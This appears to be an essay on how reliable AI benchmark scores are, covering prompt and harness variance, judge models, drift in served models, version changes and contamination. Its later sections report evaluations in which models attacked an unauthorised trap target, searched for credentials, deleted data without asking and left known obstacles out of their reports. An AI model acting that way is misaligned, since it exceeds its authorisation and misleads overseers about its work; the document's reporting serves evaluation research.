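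Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had met the original questions in their training data. Consistent with this, the drop was more common on older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. Some paraphrases may also have been less clear than the originals. The researchers checked the paraphrases mainly by looking at the pattern in the models' answers, and they call for further validation, including manual checks. Whatever the cause, a wording component that treats the original as a random draw would miss a shift that affects most models, so researchers have to report both that the wording changed and whether scores rose or fell.

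The study also shows that consistent answers can mean very little. Among smaller models, the less accurate ones tended to give the same answer to all six wordings more often. Six of the 34 models had almost identical accuracies on each benchmark, always between 22 and 27%, as we would expect if they all chose the same option number every time. Such a model would give perfectly consistent answers without understanding any of the questions.

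Rewording each question separately has a limited effect on the total, because lucky and unlucky wordings largely cancel out over thousands of questions. The effect of instructions that come before every question can't cancel out like this, but when Messing tried four versions of them for MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Wording and its interactions contributed 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which used three prompting strategies, also found that prompts contributed little variance compared with other sources.

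Messing had tried a fifth version, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, but excluded it because it changed the answer format. Many responses to it were so long that the software cut them off before they reached an answer. Including this version and marking the unfinished responses wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. Excluding it was reasonable, but the size of the wording component depends on which prompts the tester considers acceptable. Readers therefore need to see the prompts, and "we varied the prompt" is too vague to be useful.

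### Changing the harness or the scorer

For agents, the harness often matters more than the wording. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. For nine of them, it calculated how reliably the existing results rank systems (a model plus a harness) and how reliably they rank the models themselves. Reliability ranged from .935 to .994 for systems but from .148 to .841 for models.

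The two sets of figures come from the same runs. If a company plans to use a particular model with a particular harness, an advantage that comes from the pairing is part of what it wants to measure. To someone asking which model is better in general, the same advantage is error:

reliability for models = M / (M + MT / tasks + MH / harnesses + remainder / (tasks × harnesses))

M is the variance between models, MT is the model × task component, and MH is the model × harness component. Only MT and the remainder shrink as the number of tasks grows. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark with 300 tasks and two harnesses, the reliability for models was .148, and unlimited similar tasks would raise it to only .153. Unlimited tasks would add no more than about .10 on any of the benchmarks. The day example has the same structure, with runs in place of tasks and days in place of harnesses.

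Messing reached a similar conclusion about Terminal-Bench 2.0, using 22,198 trials of 17 models with six harnesses. The model × harness component had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so two models tested in one harness could differ by about 5 points because that harness suits one of them better. The leaderboard's intervals, which cover only reruns of the same 89 tasks, separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals also include variation between tasks and harnesses, all 16 pairs overlap. Messing advises treating intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

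Comparing harnesses with only one run of each can exaggerate their effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four harnesses on the same 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% to 67% depending on the harness, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers repeated one model-harness combination, two of the 15 results changed. Some of the apparent harness effect could be ordinary variation between runs, so the researchers present their figures as estimates, not as a test.

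If the scorer is a judge model, it has its own error component, because judges may favour different systems. More questions don't reduce this error, so using a single judge limits how high reliability can go. Anand estimated this ceiling for MT-Bench, with scores from 0 to 5, at .600 for a panel of nine judges that included an outdated judge and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current judges, it was .798. Readers could not tell which figure applies from the statement that "a judge model scored the answers".

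Anand also asked judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score. They agreed much more closely, and the ceiling rose to .986. However, the new format introduced another condition, the order of the answers. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. An evaluator who always put the new system first would get very consistent results that were biased in its favour.

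### Costs, small samples and hidden conditions

A tester can report which conditions varied without measuring every component. Someone who did five runs in one afternoon with one harness and one prompt can say so in a sentence. The most obvious objection, expense, applies only to the measurement, since five wordings, four harnesses and ten days make 200 combinations before anyone repeats a run.

Testers also do not need to run every combination of conditions to measure the components. The Standards do not require separate estimates for each source of error, and they accept that testers with limited resources should concentrate on the sources likely to matter most. A tester could do ten runs, each on a different day and with differently worded instructions. The spread of the ten scores would include the effects of runs, days and wording, but the tester could not tell how much each contributed.

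Small designs can also provide most of the benefit. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing projected that three judges and three wordings would reduce the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight repetitions would reduce it by a further 5%, at 120 times the cost. Hardy and colleagues estimated that running 14 tasks from each of nine benchmarks would cost $8,144 and rank models with a reliability of about .71. Running all the tasks cost more than $47,000.

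Small samples are a more serious difficulty, because they leave the size of harness effects much less certain than their existence. A tester with two harnesses has only one difference from which to estimate how much harnesses vary in general. If the standard deviation of the two scores is 3 points, and harness effects follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.3 to 96 points. Hardy and colleagues had only two or three harnesses for each of the nine benchmarks they analysed individually. On Online-Mind2Web, they estimated the reliability between harnesses, which measures how similarly two harnesses rank the same models, at .151, with a 95% interval from .004 to .577.

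Having too few models also makes reliability coefficients imprecise. Anand had 42 systems, more than most evaluations, and the uncertainty in the variance between them was still over 100% of the estimate. The smallest detectable difference between two systems, which doesn't depend on that variance, was uncertain by only about 7%. This is another reason to report errors in score points. An evaluator with four models can usefully estimate the error in each score but can say almost nothing about a reliability coefficient.

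Testers can list only the conditions they know about. Anand asked each judge to score every answer three times, to measure how much judges vary. At first, 99.8% of the repeated requests returned an exact copy of the earlier response, because software between Anand and the judges had stored it. The judges therefore appeared perfectly consistent. A report that listed every condition Anand meant to vary would have been wrong, because almost none of the repetitions had taken place. Anand discovered the problem because the logs included an identifier for each response. Detailed records can reveal conditions that the tester did not know to list, so they are worth keeping even for conditions that seem fixed.

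Unlike the other conditions, days come in order, and two successive days usually have more in common than two days in different seasons. The calculation with ten days ignored this and treated them as interchangeable. Ten runs on successive days would average out busy and quiet hours on the provider's servers, but they would miss a change that the provider made a month later. A report therefore needs to give the dates, not just say that the day varied. The retest interval is one of the conditions a report needs to state, so listing the others does not replace it.

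The studies by Hardy, Anand, Messing and their colleagues include components for tasks, harnesses, wordings, judges or repeated runs, but none includes a component for days. Their error estimates do not measure how much a score would change if someone repeated the same evaluation a month later.

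## Whether scores change when the same named model is tested later

Drift is a change over time in the scores obtained under the same model name and the same stated settings. It is the first factual point on which advocates of repeated runs and advocates of reporting the retest interval disagree. If scores vary more over a month than over an afternoon, repeated runs from one afternoon understate how far a later score may differ. If they don't, readers would lose nothing if a report omitted the interval.

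### What can change while the name stays the same

Pinning a snapshot, which means always calling the model by its dated name, prevents only one of six kinds of drift.

| What changes between the tests | Does pinning the snapshot prevent it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The provider points an alias to new weights | Yes, while the provider keeps the snapshot and really serves it | Running open weights on one's own machines |
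| Serving software, hardware or numerical precision | No | Running open weights on one's own machines |
| Hidden instructions or default settings | No | Calling the model directly and setting both oneself |
| The model that scores the answers | No | Pinning the scorer's snapshot too |
| Benchmark items or their answers | No | Using a numbered version of the benchmark |
| Live websites or tools | No | Saved copies of pages and fixed versions of tools |

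Even the "yes" in the first row has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months at the time, so testers could not have retested one after a year. Testers must also trust the provider to serve the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that covertly substitute another model, which would invalidate benchmarks run through their APIs.

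Serving software and numerical precision can have a negligible or a large effect on scores. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested a small Llama model on more than 25,000 benchmark items, then repeated the test with changes that in theory make no difference, such as another serving program, a different type of graphics processor, or one processor instead of eight. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items switched between pass and fail, but overall accuracy changed by at most 0.15 points. Storing each weight in four bits lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. A four-bit version of a larger Llama model scored 18% instead of 57%. The researchers suspected a bug in the serving program, because a spot check with other software showed a much smaller loss.

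Hidden instructions matter most to people who test a product instead of calling the model directly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in spring 2026. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, and it reversed this on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a fault kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, the model had an added instruction to keep its final responses under 100 words unless the task needed more. None of these changes affected the API, so they might have altered test results for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code but not through the API, even though the model had the same name in both.

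Such changes are not always intentional. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on the X platform got a version with altered hidden instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

If a language model scores the answers, a new version of that model may grade more strictly. Testers can check this by keeping the old answers and having the new version grade them. Any difference in scores beyond the scorer's usual inconsistency comes from the new version.

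Correcting a benchmark's items can also change a model's score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken in SWE-bench Pro, on which Claude Fable 5 averaged 80% over five runs. In one task, the instructions show a line that starts with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Other tasks have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass. If a model scored 80% overall and passed 60% of the broken tasks, it would have passed about 89% of the sound ones, so deleting the broken tasks would raise its score by about nine points.

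Live websites raise a similar problem. An agent that has to find a museum's opening hours may fail because the museum has redesigned its site, or may give the right answer and be marked wrong because the answer key is out of date. Using saved copies of the pages would prevent this but would make the task less like real use.

### The two GPT-4 versions of 2023

The best-known claim that a model got worse comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In a test of whether the models could identify prime numbers, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

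Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a test made up entirely of primes can't distinguish a model that recognises primes from one that always answers "prime". When they tried 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime), the March version nearly always called those prime too, while the June version nearly always answered "composite". A model that says "prime" 97.6% of the time, whatever the number, would score 50% on an even mixture of primes and composites, as would one that says it 2.4% of the time. On this reading, GPT-4's usual answer changed but it lost no ability, because neither version was working out the answer.

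They made a similar objection to the coding task. The June version had started adding explanatory text around its code, and the test failed any answer that would not run exactly as written. Nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

The reply does not explain the whole result. The current abstract of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* reports that accuracy in telling primes from composites fell from 84% to 51%. If about half of the numbers were composite, the March version did much better than it would have by always giving the same answer. The composites may have been easier than the ones in the reply, which left out numbers with a factor below 30. Still, the reply's verdict that all four versions were "equally awful" seems too strong for the later figures.

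A new guessing habit matters as much to a test-retest comparison as a lost ability, since either one changes the score. The researchers deliberately compared two dated versions of the model. A tester who had pinned the March snapshot would still have got it in June and avoided this change, but one who used an alias could have been affected.

*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months and found that its scores changed in steps. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, its F1 score (which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer) fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. Performance was then stable until another shift between June and July. The researchers suspected that new versions caused these shifts. If so, the length of the interval between tests mattered less than whether the model was updated during it. Scores from April and May would have agreed more closely than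 scores from March and April, even if both pairs of tests were equally far apart.

### Faults that came and went

In August and September 2025, Claude models gave worse answers because of faults in the systems that served them. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the API among the affected services, so testers who called the models directly could also have received worse answers. One fault affected requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, a small percentage at first and more from 29 August.

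InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's technical account of the three faults. The one that affected Sonnet 4 for the longest time sent requests to the wrong servers. In its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models for several days. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular type of chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

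Suppose a misdirected request had a 60% chance of success instead of 80%. A benchmark run during the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misdirected, would have lost about 3.2 points (0.16 × 20). If only 1% of requests were misdirected, a typical run would have lost 0.2 points, too little to notice. Agents would have been more vulnerable because one task can take many requests. With 20 requests per task and an independent 1% chance of misdirecting each one, 18% of tasks would include at least one misdirected request.

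A longer interval between tests would not have made this fault easier to find. Tests on 31 July and 30 September would both have missed it, whereas tests on 31 July and 31 August might have shown a drop. People's abilities can also rise and fall, but a fault in serving a model can start and stop within hours. Anthropic admitted that the problem had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

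### How often audits find changes

These incidents became known because users complained or researchers happened to look. Estimating how common changes are requires checking many models regularly, including those that nobody suspects of changing. Running full benchmarks that often is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

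Their own method is much cheaper. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate a little from request to request, so the researchers compare averages over two neighbouring windows of 24 hourly requests. In experiments on their own models, the method could detect a single step of further training. They estimate that hourly checks on one model would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

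The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) for a combined 42.8 years. Hourly checks came to about 375,000 comparisons, so the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. They therefore flagged a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

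During monitoring, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. No changes were flagged on OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years, or on Hyperbolic's and DeepSeek's endpoints over shorter periods. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. All but three of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, even though their weights are public.

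If changes occur at random at the average rate, we can calculate the chance that an endpoint changes between two tests:

| Rate of changes | Within a week | Within a month | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 a year, the average | 2% | 7% | 58% |
| 2.2 a year, the highest | 4% | 17% | 89% |

OpenAI's rate could be above zero even though there were no changes in 6.9 years. A rate as high as 0.43 a year would still produce no changes in 5% of such samples, and it would mean a 35% chance of a change within a year. These calculations are rough because changes may cluster and a provider may alter several models at once.

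A flagged change also may not affect benchmark scores. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the provider split text into tokens, and Kübler and colleagues showed that new serving software can alter individual answers without affecting accuracy. So 0.86 a year is not an estimate of how often scores drift. The strict threshold could also have hidden smaller changes. The method works only with endpoints that return probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

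Two audits from 2026 compare the text of the answers instead. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, sent a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. Stability differed substantially between providers of the same model, and within single providers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tested whether a provider is serving the model it advertises, which is hard because honest providers may serve the same model with different software. Their audit stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints, and it needed only a few hundred requests to detect a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time. This makes it a useful check on a pinned snapshot. The result on honest endpoints validates the method but does not show that those endpoints never change.

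### Fifteen days of GardenBench

*GardenBench* measures scores directly every day. The benchmark has just over 100 tests in 11 groups. The tasks include decoding words, counting the clothes in a photograph of a wardrobe, finding a hidden sentence in a long text, and listing the stops between two stations on a transit map. Models get one attempt at each test, without tools, and pass only if their answer matches the correct one exactly and takes no more than five minutes.

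The researchers tested 16 models from seven providers between 17 and 31 August 2026, always at 2 a.m. Eastern time. They tested eleven models every day. To save money, they tested three weekly and two "bi-weekly", including the top scorer, GPT-5.6 Sol. A complete run takes up to an hour.

Every model's score fluctuated, and some models changed places. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 72%. GPT-5.6 Sol led on 17 August but trailed GPT-5.5 on 23 and 26 August. No model's scores trended consistently up or down. The paper concludes that performance varies meaningfully from day to day and that models may improve or degrade after release.

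The design does not support that conclusion because each model was run only once a day, so day-to-day change can't be separated from ordinary variation between runs. Two runs on the same day would have shown how much of the fluctuation occurs even when the day doesn't change. Testing at the same hour and giving every model the same prompts doesn't remove sampling noise.

Run-to-run noise could easily be large enough to explain the results. Suppose a model's answers vary as much as those of the invented model with 120 even chances, which had an average within-item variance of .06. The paper's table of tasks lists 107 tests in total, so the standard deviation of the model's score between runs would be √(.06/107), or 2.4 points. Two such models with true averages of 73% and 72% would then rank in the wrong order nearly 40% of the time, even if neither changed.

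The two DeepSeek models had the largest fluctuations, but they can't process images, so they took only the 35 text tests. With the same within-item variance, their standard deviation would be 4.1 points. A shorter test gives noisier scores, so the comparison with other models is weak evidence of how stable DeepSeek's service is.

The audit by Chauvin and colleagues also makes daily changes to every model seem unlikely. At the average rate of change they found, we would expect about 0.6 changes across all 16 models in 15 days. Busier servers could still affect daily scores without any change to the models. One model, Kimi K2.6, exceeded the five-minute limit on 8% of its tests, so slower responses could lower its score even if its answers were no worse.

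An earlier trial, from 20 to 28 July, offers at most suggestive evidence that a change to a model lowered its score. GPT-5.6 Sol reached almost 75% on 26 July and scored lower the next day, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release. However, the trial included only one run per day, and the drop followed the model's highest score. A worse run tends to follow an unusually lucky one even if the model has not changed.

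Running everything twice a day would let the researchers estimate the two variances separately, but would raise the daily cost from about $50 to about $100. Even then, under the assumptions above, fifteen days of data would give them only about an even chance of detecting a day-to-day standard deviation of two points. The existing design is better suited to finding lasting changes. If a model's average fell by two points and stayed there, the means of the 30 daily scores before the drop and the 30 after it would differ by more than three standard errors. The benchmark's low cost helps here because the researchers can afford to keep running it.

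### How large a drop a retest can detect

Take the invented model again, whose score on 500 fixed items has a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, and suppose that its true average falls by two points between the first test and the retest. Between single runs, ordinary noise can easily produce a fall of that size. Averaging over several runs on each occasion reduces the error:

| Runs on each occasion | Standard error of the difference | Size of a two-point fall | Chance of a significant result |
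|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 1.3 standard errors | 25% |
| 5 | 0.7 points | 2.9 standard errors | 82% |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 4.1 standard errors | 98% |

A tester who does one run on each occasion will therefore miss a real two-point fall three times out of four. Even if both runs scored exactly 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the change would extend about three points either way, so finding no significant drift between two runs is weak evidence that performance hasn't changed. With ten runs on each occasion and equal averages, the interval shrinks to about one point either way, and the tester can reasonably rule out a two-point fall.

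These figures assume that runs on different days vary no more than runs on the same day. If there is a one-point day effect, as in the earlier comparison of designs, the two-point fall is again 1.3 standard errors when the ten runs on each side of the comparison are all done on one day, but three standard errors when each run is done on a different day. A tester who wants to know whether a model has changed lastingly therefore needs to run it on several dates on each side.

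The choice of items can also hide a change. Anthropic tested its instruction about shorter answers for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. When it later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. More runs of the first set might not have revealed the drop if its tasks did not depend on long answers.

Comparing results item by item makes better use of the same runs. Kübler and colleagues look only at items whose result changed. If only noise caused the changes, each item was as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail, so the tester can treat the changes like coin tosses. The invented model's result would change on about 60 of 500 items between two runs. A two-point fall could consist of 35 new failures and 25 new passes, and chance alone would produce a split at least that unfavourable about 12% of the time. A more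 consistent model might have the same two-point fall with only 12 changed items, 11 of them new failures and one a new pass. Chance alone would produce a split at least that unfavourable only about 0.3% of the time.

Questions that get the same result on every run add to the cost of testing but do little to help detect drift. When Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, almost half of the questions had the same result every time. The remaining questions included 86% of those whose results changed in a later comparison with a four-bit version. A tester with a fixed budget could drop the stable questions and spend the savings on more runs or more test dates. The shortened benchmark would be suitable only for detecting changes, since its average score would not show how well the model does on the full set.

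### When to report the gap and when to report the changes

The retest interval is most informative when a tester uses a provider's endpoint or a finished product and cannot find out what has changed. For a model, unlike a person, time matters only because someone may alter the system, so the interval indicates how likely it is that this happened between tests. At the audit's average rate, a change is about eight times as likely between tests a year apart as between tests a month apart.

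A record of what changed between two runs, where one exists, is better evidence than the length of the gap, because testers can measure the effect of a known change. If the harness version changed, for example, a tester can rerun the benchmark with both versions on the same day and compare the scores directly.

Testers seldom have a complete record of changes to a commercial API. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Nebius, one of the two that replied, added that it makes changes regularly. A report that lists only the changes its tester knew about may therefore look more reassuring than it should.

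Calendar dates are more useful here than an interval such as "a retest after one month". Someone who tested Sonnet 4 on 31 August 2025 could not have known that day about the fault in Anthropic's servers, but readers who have the date can now match it with the incident report. For a product such as Claude Code, the version number is also useful because Anthropic shipped two of its three corrections in numbered releases.

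A tester can run an open-weight model on a private machine as a control in each session, using the same harness, items and scorer as for the commercial model. If both models' scores fall by more than run-to-run noise would explain, the cause is probably something they share, such as an updated scorer or a redesigned website. If only the commercial model's score falls, the cause is more likely to be on the provider's side.

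## Whether a new model version is the same test-taker

Drift is hard to deal with because testers don't know what has changed. When a developer announces a new version, everyone knows that the model has changed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The new version has its own name in the API (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*), so a tester can run the same benchmark on both. But before we can say what a difference in their scores means, we need to decide whether the two versions count as one test-taker measured twice.

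### Two ways to describe a version change

One argument for calling two versions of a model different test-takers is that their weights differ. Another is that both versions can take a test at the same moment, while a patient can't be tested alongside the same patient a year later. On this view, a gap between their scores is a comparison, like a gap between two pupils. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the old one on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and 9 points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science. OpenAI was trying to build a better model, and if we counted those points as measurement error, every successful release would make the benchmark look unreliable.

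Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may see it differently. They use one continuing product and want to know whether the prompts and habits that worked on the old version in October will still work in December. Like the employer who selects trainees a year ahead, they need a measure that includes real change.

A higher score in science does little for a user whose requests have stopped working with the new version. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and reports that most feedback on it was negative. This is one commentator's reading of the reactions, and annoyed users may be more likely to post.

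The first view is right about the statistics. A reliability coefficient needs a group of test-takers, and two versions of Astra provide only one pair of scores. Someone could test the old and new versions of 20 AI products and correlate the two sets of scores. The result would be useful to a company choosing a product for next year. But it would mostly measure how unevenly developers improve their products, so calling it the benchmark's reliability would be misleading. The users' view is a good reason to report instead which tasks the old version could do and the new one can't.

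Product names are also a poor guide to which model descends from which. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol is both the baseline for GPT-6 Astra and the predecessor of GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can write working attacks on software flaws, its best score was 22.1%, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol did better when both models wrote similar amounts, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached its higher maximum by writing much more. The name "Sol" seems to mark a place in OpenAI's price list. A reader who took the two ExploitGym scores for a test and retest of the same model would see a drop of eight points and might wrongly conclude that the model had lost ability.

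Even a full version name may cover several test-takers. OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes an October update to two models whose names were already in use in September. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) but had different safeguards. With the separate biological filters turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. A tester who recorded only "GPT-6.2 Astra" would have seen refusals rise from almost none to 100% in under three weeks.

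### What "about the same" can mean

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. These evaluations test whether a model stays within its instructions and reports honestly on its work. But the new models more often left known obstacles out of their reports.

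To interpret "similarly", a reader needs to know how much scores vary when nothing has changed. With the median run-to-run noise that Bjarnason and colleagues found, the difference between two single runs of an unchanged agent would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A two-point gap between versions could therefore be noise, and a real two-point loss could go unnoticed.

Many alignment tests count unwanted actions. If two versions of a model each misbehave in 50 of 500 independent attempts at such a test, both rates are 10%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 3.7 percentage points either way. The new version could be no worse, or it could misbehave over a third more often, and the results would be consistent with either. To claim that two versions are the same, a tester should first decide how large a difference would matter, then show that the interval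 excludes anything larger. For a limit of two points, that would take about 1,730 attempts by each version, even if the observed rates were identical.

It is even harder to tell whether two versions behave alike when the misbehaviour is rare. To compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, kept each earlier conversation fixed, and had both models write the next turn. A monitoring model then flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags and GPT-6 Astra 34, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce. If a later version received 44, that would be 29% more than GPT-6 Astra, but a difference of ten flags could easily arise by chance. Even a test with 54,000 tasks could therefore miss a substantial rise in the most serious kind of misbehaviour.

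The test itself may also change between versions. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model attempts very hard or impossible hacking problems while an easier target, which it has no permission to attack, sits nearby as a trap. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. The system card first put the rate of substantial attacks on the trap at 55.4%. After the test was revised in September, the card gave rates of 59.6% for attempts and 53.0% for successful ones.

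These figures may count slightly different acts. OpenAI also warns that its comparison values for older models can come from later versions of those models. GPT-6 Astra made no attack in either version of the test, so the two models clearly differ. But if two model versions were only four points apart, a reader comparing scores from different documents could not tell whether the model or the test had changed.

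### When the average stays the same but the items change

Two model versions that each pass 400 of 500 tasks may agree on every task, or they may disagree on as many as 200, if each fails 100 tasks that the other passes. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a task that the old version passed and the new one fails. Each negative flip may break something for a company that built its software around the old version.

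Some flips are only noise, since even a rerun of an unchanged model can change the result on many tasks. To find how much of the disagreement comes from the new version, a tester can run each version at least twice and subtract:

disagreement between versions − average disagreement within a version = average of (change in the chance of success)²

The formula is exact on average if the runs are independent. Suppose that two runs of the same version disagree on 12% of tasks, while a run of the old version and a run of the new one disagree on 20%. The difference, 8%, is the average squared change in a task's chance of success. This could mean that 40 of the 500 tasks reversed completely, 20 in each direction, which would leave the overall score unchanged. It could also mean that the chance of success rose or fell by one half on 160 tasks. The formula can't distinguish these cases, but more runs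 of the affected tasks could.

OpenAI's results by category show the same kind of cancellation. GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags in total than GPT-5.6 Sol, but more for searching for passwords and other credentials. GPT-6 Sol also received fewer flags overall than its predecessor, but more for sending data where it should not go. SecureBio found mixed changes across its biology benchmarks for GPT-6.2 Astra, with no clear overall rise or fall. These are changes in groups of items, so they understate how much the results on individual items changed.

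Choosing items because an older version failed them also biases the comparison in favor of the new version. Suppose two versions each mishandle 100 of 1,000 requests every time, and 40 of these requests are the same for both. The versions are equally good, but on a test built from the old version's 100 failures, the old version scores 0% and the new one 60%. A test built from the new version's failures would reverse the scores.

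OpenAI built one set of safety tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. For another, it used attacking models to write prompts meant to defeat earlier GPT models. It describes the older models' lower refusal rates on this set as expected. Such tests can show whether known weaknesses remain, but they exaggerate how much safer the new version is in general. Drawing items at random, or collecting failures from both versions, would give a fairer comparison.

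### Published answers and remembered answers

Taking a benchmark does not change a model snapshot. But if people publish the questions and solutions, a developer may collect them in the training data for the next version. This contamination resembles a practice effect in people, because earlier exposure raises the later score.

Practice usually helps only the people who took the test, but contamination can help a model version that has never taken it, including one from a rival developer. Contamination also tends to increase the longer a benchmark has been public, because more people copy and discuss it. Psychologists can reduce carryover by waiting for people to forget, but a longer interval between model versions gives the later one more opportunity to learn the answers in training. Rerunning the later version won't reveal the problem, because memorised answers raise its score on every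 run.

The best remedy is the AI equivalent of an alternate form, a test with items too recent to be in the training data. ExploitBench tests how far models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in its models' training data, so it made an internal version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | Recently disclosed flaws |
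|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 31.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.4% | 0% |

We can't treat these large drops as measurements of contamination, because the recent flaws may be harder to exploit and the scoring may differ. ExploitBench tests for increasingly powerful steps towards control of a program, while the internal figures count complete successes. If the difficulty and scoring were equal, most of GPT-6 Astra's score on the older test would have come from exposure to the flaws. Otherwise, an unknown part of the 68.5-point drop is unrelated to memory. Having security experts who know neither set attempt both would help to separate the effect of exposure from these other differences.

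The three models ranked in the same order on both tests, so contamination did not obviously distort their ranking. It could more easily distort a comparison over time, because the later model may have seen more of the answers.

Flaws disclosed in the summer of 2026 could be in the training data of a model released the following year, so a test that was fair to GPT-6 Astra could favour its successor. The test with the trap may have the same problem. OpenAI designed it after a security incident and did not build training exercises to target it, but a description has been public since September. To compare two versions, a tester needs items newer than the later version's training data.

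### Agents that keep their files

Starting every run in a fresh session prevents carryover for an ordinary model, but it may not for agents that keep files between sessions. OpenAI's dots are always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, and each has its own cloud computer.

Suppose such an agent has the abilities of the invented model, with an even chance on 120 of 500 tasks, and that it saves its answers from the first run and looks them up on the second. If it never learned which answers were right, it would repeat every pass and failure, so the two runs would agree perfectly even though it had guessed on 120 tasks. If it were told which answers were right, it could keep its 60 correct guesses and try the other 60 again, and its score would rise from about 80% to about 86%. Human retests have the same two problems, repeated errors in the first case and learning in the second.

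A longer interval doesn't help here, because the agent can read a file as easily after a year as after an hour. The tester can delete the files, an option psychologists lack, but it is often better to copy the agent's whole computer before the first run and start every run from that copy. The agent then keeps whatever it has learned about its user but has no record of the test. This requires sufficient access to the agent's computer.

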